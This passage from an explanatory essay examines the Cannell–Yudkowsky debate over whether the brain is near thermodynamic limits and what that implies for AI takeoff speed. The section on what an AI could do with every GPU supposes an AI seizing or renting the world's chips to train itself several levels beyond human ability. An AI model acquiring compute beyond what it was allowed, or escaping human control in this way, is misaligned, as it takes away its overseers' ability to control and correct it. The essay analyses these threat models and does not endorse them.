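B is the bandwidth, which spxtr took to be 5 gigahertz, S is the received power, and N is the noise power. Thermal noise in a hot cable is about 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ watts, so S/N is nearly 4 billion and the capacity is about 160 billion bits a second. Dividing the heat by the capacity and the length gives 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, 1/200 of the low end of Cannell's range.

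A weaker signal would be even more efficient, because heat falls in proportion to power while capacity falls much more slowly. With 1 milliwatt instead of 1 watt, the same calculation gives about 0.0001 femtojoules. Erdil called the argument "fairly convincing pending an answer from Jacob".

Cannell replied that real coaxial devices use 1 to 5 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. As spxtr pointed out, those figures include the powered electronics at each end, and one of the data sheets listed the device's power only as less than 1 watt. Cannell also doubted that spxtr's method captured everything, since each new bit has to set electrons moving again. DaemonicSigil answered that any such effect would already show up in the measured loss. The measured loss is the strongest part of spxtr's case. The capacity is a theoretical maximum that no ordinary receiver reaches, so the cable doesn't strictly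 pass Cannell's test, but it does show that the metal isn't the obstacle to passing.

Cannell also changed the length of the tile for larger wires to the mean free path, the average distance an electron travels between collisions, about 40 nanometres in copper. This lowered his estimate to around 1 femtojoule per millimetre, close to the value for real cables but still about 20 times spxtr's figure. Byrnes objected that two wires can have the same resistance but very different mean free paths, and that no ordinary electrical measurement could tell them apart. If the mean free path determined the energy of a signal, it would be easy to measure.

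Cannell's argument was stronger for chips. A coaxial cable is thousands of times wider than a chip's wires, and DaemonicSigil agreed that the argument from cables doesn't apply to chip wires. A chip wire is so short that sending a bit requires charging the whole wire. For these wires, the case against Cannell depends on Byrnes's point about voltage.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had offered the prize, announced the results in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). The winners, who received $150 each, included Erdil, DaemonicSigil and Byrnes, and he also singled out spxtr's cable calculation. Cannell had contributed part of the prize money. Oldenziel had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, but the debate left him "much more skeptical", and he now thought the tile model was probably invalid. He described himself as a layman and awarded the prizes for new and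 substantive arguments, without ruling on who was right. His change of mind is therefore better evidence of how the debate looked to an attentive reader than of the physics.

### Multiplying with charges or with bits

The other half of Cannell's minimum comes from synapses. His 65,536 carriers at 0.1 eV each use about 6,500 eV per multiplication, which DaemonicSigil rounds to 6,000. DaemonicSigil's digital alternative needs only 0.32 eV, enough to erase 16 bits. Even if the brain needs noise, that wouldn't support Cannell's minimum, because a machine can turn a little heat into work by taking in a random bit from its surroundings.

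Cannell called the 0.32 eV figure "nonsense", partly because DaemonicSigil had not considered how anyone would build such a multiplier. An ordinary circuit for multiplying two 8-bit numbers produces 64 one-bit products and combines them with 56 small adders, each with two outputs. It overwrites all 176 of these bits every time it multiplies. DaemonicSigil counts only 16 bits, which assumes that the circuit works reversibly internally, clears its intermediate results without erasing them, and recovers the energy of its signals.

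The table shows how much the estimates depend on these assumptions. The first and last rows are the two writers' own figures, and the middle rows apply their energy figures per bit to the ordinary circuit. The tenfold allowance for wires is also Cannell's. All rows assume 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ multiplications a second.

| Method | Energy per multiplication | Total power | How many times more a 10-watt brain uses |
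|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits erased at the Landauer limit | 0.32 eV | 5–50 microwatts | 200,000–2 million |
| 176 bits erased at the Landauer limit | 3 eV | 50–500 microwatts | 20,000–200,000 |
| 176 bits at 1 eV each | 176 eV | 3–30 milliwatts | 350–3,500 |
| The same, with ten times the energy for wires | 1,760 eV | 30–300 milliwatts | 35–350 |
| Analog, 65,536 carriers at 0.1 eV each | 6,500 eV | 0.1–1 watt | 10–100 |

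Yudkowsky's figure of half a million fits only the first row, so it holds only for a machine that is reversible internally. Cannell's conclusion requires something close to the last row. Even at his own figure of 1 eV per bit, a bare digital multiplier seems to use somewhat less energy than his analog one.

Cannell would object to comparing a synapse with a bare multiplier, because a synapse also stores the strength of its connection, adjusts it as the brain learns and amplifies the signal. In the prize thread he estimated that a digital circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do all this. At 1 eV per transistor, with his allowance for wires, each operation would use 100,000 to a million eV. At 10¹⁴ operations a second, the total would be 1.6 to 16 watts, which would put a 10-watt brain close to the limit for conventional electronics. He gave no design for the circuit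 in the thread, so the estimate is hard to check.

### Thousands of molecules per spike

Yudkowsky joined the same thread with what he called a sanity check. When a spike reaches a synapse, about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter carry the signal across, and the cell later has to pump them back. Thousands of ions flow through the membrane of the next cell, which has to pump them out again. Each of these steps is irreversible. Yudkowsky couldn't see how such a process could be within a factor of a thousand of the thermodynamic limit, and he didn't think Cannell's post addressed the question.

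Cannell replied that the number of molecules reflects the amount of work a synapse does. He thought evidence from neuroscience and artificial networks ruled out the view that a synapse performs a single one-bit operation, a view that makes synapses seem enormously wasteful. Yudkowsky answered that none of this explained why the work should take 10,000 molecules.

Yudkowsky and Cannell both had a point. By Cannell's formula for analog signals, a cell that represents a number by how many molecules it releases needs tens of thousands of them for 8 bits of precision. But that requirement comes from representing numbers this way. Eight reliable switches can hold the same number, and at Cannell's figure of 1 eV per switch they need 8 eV. Yudkowsky was asking about the best method that physics allows, while Cannell had calculated the energy needed to do well with the brain's method.

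Another commenter accepted Cannell's figure for precise analog multiplication but argued that thinking might not require that multiplication, even if modeling a synapse does. Simulating the particles of a gas might take 10¹⁵ operations a second, but nobody would say that the gas performs those operations. The commenter also pointed out that an engineer could show that a 1980s transistor needed all of its energy to work, but would learn nothing from this about what a redesigned transistor could do.

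Cannell said that how well the brain uses its synapses is a question about software. People rate a GPU by the operations it can perform, even though a student's first program may waste most of its capacity. This is a reasonable way to compare hardware, but it narrows his claim. Even if his argument succeeds, it shows at most that the brain uses little energy per synaptic operation. To show that a machine needs about as much energy as the brain to think as well as a person, he would also have to show that it needs about as many such operations.

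### What neuroscientists and physicists have found

William Levy and Victoria Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, estimate that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. Cannell's minimum is 0.1 to 1 watt for each, so the cortex uses roughly what he thinks the synapses need and a few times what he thinks the wires need. As with chips, this supports his estimate of how much energy such devices use but doesn't show whether they have to use that much.

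Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron computes about 10⁸ times less efficiently than the theoretical best, a much larger gap than even Yudkowsky's. They count the information in a neuron's output, whereas Cannell counts an operation at every synapse. By their estimate, a neuron needs 2,000 to 2,500 synaptic inputs to fire once, so counting each input as a useful computation makes the brain seem thousands of times more efficient than counting only the output.

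In 2020 the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy interviewed several physicists about the brain's computing power. Jess Riedel considered it very unlikely that the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit, and mentioned biological systems that use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits (*Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020*, 2020). Jared Kaplan thought that most of the brain's computation probably shows up as information passing between synapses. He compared using the Landauer limit as an upper bound on the brain's computation to using the world's population as an upper bound on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election.

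David Wolpert's view is the closest to Cannell's. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert January 23 2020* (2020), he says that the brain uses so much energy that one should presume evolution has highly optimised the brain's thermodynamic efficiency. He also reports that physicists in his field see reversible computing as a non-starter. But evolution could only optimise the materials and cells it had, so Wolpert and Riedel could both be right.

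## What the dispute implies for takeoff speed and for AI beyond the human brain

Cannell cared about the energy in wires and synapses because he thought it limited how suddenly AI could improve. In his 2022 post, he argued that improving chips a millionfold beyond the brain might take two decades at the usual pace, but an AI that designed its own hardware might get there much sooner. If the brain is already near the practical limit, however, he argued that engineers will have used up most of the possible gains just to match it, leaving little room for sudden improvement.

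Within days of DaemonicSigil's reply, Cannell published a more careful version, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. "Foom" is slang for the fastest kind of takeoff, in which an AI goes from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilisation in days or hours. Cannell considers it possible but unlikely. He argues that an AI's intelligence, by which he means its power to predict and steer the world, can't exceed roughly

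intelligence per operation × operations per joule × joules

or the same product with dollars in place of joules, whichever is smaller. To foom, an AI would have to gain many orders of magnitude almost at once, from better software, more efficient hardware or simply more of it.

### What an AI could do with every GPU

New chips take months or years to arrive. Yudkowsky's faster route is nanotechnology, in which molecular machines would build better computers. Cannell thinks this is probably unrealistic, because living cells are already about as good as such machines can be. A computer made of them would resemble a vat of brains and take years or decades to train. He therefore calculated what an AI could do if it seized every existing chip.

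In 2023 he put the world's pool of high-end GPUs at under a million, each performing about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they could perform about 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a week. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations, and assumed that each level beyond that takes ten times as many as the last. At the high end of his range, the first step beyond human level needs 10²⁷ operations, more than every GPU could manage in a week. At the low end, he thought an AI might climb three levels in that time. (His own figures give two levels in little more than a day, but the third would take almost twelve days more.)

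The AI would also have to obtain the chips. Cannell, who helps run a marketplace for renting GPUs, estimated that only about a tenth were available to rent, and that renting every top model would cost $20 million a day. If the AI couldn't train efficiently across scattered data centres, it would have 10 to 100 times less computing power. He names several developments that would make foom more plausible, including a breakthrough in such training, a much larger rental market and signs that human-level AI needs only 10²⁴ operations.

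Cannell thinks AIs will obviously become much smarter than people, mainly by running faster on much more power. He expects smooth but "crazy transformative" progress towards a singularity, or runaway growth, around 2048. He also called the brain's efficiency an argument for human-level AI arriving soon, because a brain near the limit can't be doing much more computation than a GPU. In the comments on *Doom from Foom #2*, he agreed with much of a scenario in which automated researchers at a leading lab speed up work on their own successors, though he expected large training runs to remain necessary. Another commenter thought this could bring a hundredfold improvement in 6 to 12 months, which would be far slower than foom but still fast by most people's standards.

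### How much better ordinary chips can get

Cannell's premise has held up fairly well for ordinary chips. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate how far today's kind of chip can improve in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. All three worked at Epoch, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and Erdil had taken part in the argument about wires. They add the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires, and give each uncertain quantity a range. For example, a switch uses 0.2 to 6 eV, and an operation on 4-bit numbers takes 30 to 3,000 switches. Sampling randomly from these ranges gives a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. After adjusting for precision, that is about 200 times better than Nvidia's H100, a leading GPU of 2023, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of five either way. Energy efficiency has doubled about every 2.7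 years, so at that pace the remaining gains would take about two decades.

Ho and colleagues assume that energy rises with the square of the precision. An 8-bit operation would then use about 5,300 eV, close to the 6,500 eV that Cannell's formula gives for an analog multiplication. A chip at this limit could perform the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ operations a second on 0.09 to 0.9 watts, 12 to 120 times less than a 10-watt brain uses. The agreement with Cannell's formula doesn't count against DaemonicSigil, because Ho and colleagues assume that chips lose the energy of their signals. They also leave out reversible and optical machines, and designs that combine memory with processing.

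Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note, look at a wider range of machines and other ways to improve AI. For chips near the Landauer limit, they assume an 8-bit operation erases about 10 bits, which allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, compared with about 10¹³ today. Like DaemonicSigil's count of 16 bits, the 10-bit estimate holds only if the circuit erases almost nothing in intermediate steps.

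| Way to improve AI | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| Better chips of today's kind | 200-fold |
| Chips near the Landauer limit (including the 200-fold above) | about 3 million-fold |
| Better software | about 10¹³-fold |
| More chips, using solar energy captured on Earth | about 300,000-fold |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | a further billionfold |

Thermodynamic limits constrain only the chips. Without energy from space, the estimates add up to about 24 orders of magnitude. If Cannell is right that people will only build conventional chips, the total falls to about 20.

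### More electricity

Byrnes pointed out in the prize thread that an AI could use a thousand times as much power as a brain and its electricity would still cost less per hour than the minimum wage where he lives. That much power is about 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Cannell largely agreed, but replied that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of electricity, enough for only 250 million such machines. That is still more than the number of workers in the United States, and the machines could run around the clock.

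Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made a similar objection to the 2022 post. Cannell had estimated that a thousand GPUs could run a thousand brain-sized AIs on one megawatt. Each would cost about $2,000 a year in power and cooling, or up to $20,000 to rent the hardware. Kokotajlo took these figures to show that energy hardly mattered. Cannell conceded that energy was probably not a "taut constraint" on the first human-level AI, but maintained that it would be for a superintelligence.

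So far, the chips cost much more than the power. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100, which sold for $30,000 in 2023, would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. (Cannell had guessed that one would cost over $100 billion.) These figures don't affect Cannell's premise, but they weaken the inference from it to his conclusion, because a machine that wastes energy can still be cheap.

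### More chips

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, suggested that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory and run it from a single power plant. Cannell answered that a one-gigawatt plant could power about a million GPUs, more than Nvidia made in a year. He didn't think Nvidia and TSMC could easily increase output by many orders of magnitude, and said even a tenfold increase would take time.

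In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips known as TPUs, with as much computing power as 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, Broadcom ships roughly ten times as many chips a year as the few hundred thousand that Cannell attributed to Nvidia in 2023, an increase that took about three years. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

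Growth over years doesn't help an AI take off in days, so Cannell's point about manufacturing stands. But that growth changes his calculation of what an AI could do with existing chips. The chips Broadcom shipped that quarter could perform 10²⁷ operations in about six days. That is enough to train an AI one level beyond human, even by the high end of Cannell's estimate. He had expected this bound to loosen over time. He also argued that each year without a foom makes one harder, because people also become more capable with AI's help.

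His figure of 250 million machines now looks low as a limit on how many AIs could run at once. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist, if they run on cheap models. At 20 kilowatts each, they would need about 40 terawatts, so each must use far less. But an agent running on a cheap model isn't necessarily the equal of a person.

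### Smaller and colder machines

Cannell had also argued that heat prevents brains from shrinking or speeding up. He calculated that a brain running at a billion cycles a second would give off about 10⁹ watts per square metre and become hotter than the surface of the sun. He used the formula for an object that loses heat only by radiation, as in empty space. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, objected that brains and chips lose heat by touching something cooler, such as blood or a metal heat sink.

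Wentworth then worked out what happens when a machine shrinks. Suppose its wires use most of the power. If the radius R halves, every wire is half as long and the power halves. The surface area falls to a quarter, so each square centimetre has to shed twice as much heat. But the heat also has half as far to travel, which doubles the temperature gradient that drives it out. With T for the machine's temperature and T₀ for the coolant's, the balance is

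C₁ T R / R² = C₂ (T − T₀) / R

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. R cancels, so the smaller machine runs no hotter. Wentworth wasn't confident that the gradient would behave this way in practice.

Cannell replied that he had used the radiation formula only to show how hot a machine would get without cooling, and that the argument about size wasn't central to his case. He also pointed out that shrinking a brain shortens its wires but doesn't reduce the energy its synapses use. This is a good objection, but its effect is modest. If wires and synapses each produce half the heat, a brain with a tenth of the radius produces 55% as much heat, and under Wentworth's assumptions it needs a temperature difference 5.5 times as large to remove it. Brain tissue is at most about 2.5°C warmer than blood, so the difference would rise to about 14°C. A machine could use chilled water to achieve this, though an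 animal would struggle to keep its blood that cold.

Wentworth suggested that a machine could also use liquid nitrogen. This would remove heat much faster, but it wouldn't save energy overall. At a tenth of room temperature the Landauer limit is ten times lower, but a perfect refrigerator needs nine joules of work to pump each joule of heat back up to room temperature, which exactly cancels the saving. Cannell agreed that cooling doesn't improve efficiency. Colder coolant would therefore allow a denser or faster machine without bringing it closer to the thermodynamic limit.

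### Brains and data centres

Wentworth concluded more broadly from the argument about heat that the brain may be the best possible design for an organ that has to run on little food, fit through a birth canal and grow from cells, but that an engineer faces none of these restrictions. If just one of them severely limits brains and is easy for a machine to avoid, AI could far outperform brains even if evolution has optimized the brain perfectly within those restrictions. Machines can also copy what they have learned, so a new machine doesn't have to learn from scratch as a child does.

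Byrnes argued that even if Cannell is right about efficiency, someone who mastered synthetic biology could fill warehouses with millions of living brains, each too large to fit in a human skull and cooled by liquid at 1°C. Cannell replied that they would take too long to train, since silicon's main advantage is speed. Byrnes agreed that this might rule them out in a fast takeoff, but said it would not do so in every scenario where AI threatens humanity.

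Cannell doubted that larger brains would help much, because whales and elephants have room for bigger ones, yet their brains levelled off at about the same order of magnitude of neurons and synapses as human brains. A commenter replied that this count includes the cerebellum, which helps control movement, and that elephants have fewer than 6 billion neurons in the cortex, compared with about 18 billion in humans. Another commenter calculated that if a human-level AI took 10²⁸ operations to train, one 10,000 times larger would take about 10³⁶, so a factory-sized brain is unlikely to be an early step in a takeoff.

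A commenter on *Doom from Foom #2* objected that if chimpanzee brains are also efficient, efficiency didn't stop humans from far surpassing chimpanzees. Cannell's post had already described human brains as ordinary primate brains, somewhat enlarged and trained for longer. He credits the human advance to language, which let people pool their knowledge and pass it on, and he thinks such a transition can happen only once. But on this account our ancestors gained enormous power with little change in their brains' computing efficiency. AIs that share exact copies of their knowledge might make a similar gain.

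### Better software

Habryka made the simplest objection to using thermodynamics against foom: an AI that rewrites its own code doesn't change the efficiency of the chips it runs on. Cannell replied that Yudkowsky's AI would need better hardware once it had exhausted the gains from software, and that the physical limits applied at that point. Cannell later agreed that the main question about a fast takeoff was how much software could improve.

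Cannell doubts that a design radically better than the brain's is easy to find, because evolution arrived at similar brains in several distant lineages and human researchers then rediscovered the same solution in neural networks. He draws a similar lesson from video games. Programmers needed only a few years to get the most out of each new generation of hardware, and even the best programming could not make a modern game run on an old Atari. Cannell admits that this argument is "softer and less quantitative" than his physics, though he says his record of predictions supports it.

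Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample is AlphaZero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell answers that AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs and played far more games than a person could in a lifetime. He adds that Go is so simple that a small, fast network can master it, while most of a human brain's capacity is wasted on it. One commenter was unconvinced, because AI had also beaten people at Dota 2, a video game much more complicated than Go.

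Since then, AI has become cheaper much faster than hardware has improved. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year, six times as fast as the cost of computing power. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures this on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. If the trend continued, costs would fall a millionfold in a little over five years. That is much too slow for foom, but far faster than Cannell's two decades for a similar gain in hardware.

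Falling prices don't reflect better software alone, though. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a smaller drop, of 5 to 10 times a year, and attributes it to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. A lower price for an existing ability also doesn't give AI a new one. Neither trend is evidence about whether the brain is near a thermodynamic limit, but both make it harder to argue that such a limit implies slow progress in AI.

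The estimate that software could still improve by 13 orders of magnitude is much shakier. Davidson and colleagues start from 10²⁴ operations for a human lifetime of learning and assume that a future model, GPT-6, would need 10²⁹, a gap of 5 orders of magnitude. They add another 4 to 12 because people spend little of their lives studying and evolution searches blindly, then take the middle of the resulting range of 9 to 17. Cannell's estimates leave much less room, since he thought in 2023 that GPT-4's training had used about as much computation as a human lifetime.

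How quickly AI could use up whatever room for improvement there is depends on how well it can do research. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* (2025) argues that progress is more likely than not to accelerate once AI has fully automated work on software. But when Epoch AI tested six models on its own work in November 2026, including two of the most capable, none met its standard for employees. Even with full automation and millions of automated researchers, progress might be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results, according to a July 2026 report described in Epoch AI's *The future of AI*. If so, Cannell could be right about the speed of takeoff for reasons unrelated to the energy required per bit.
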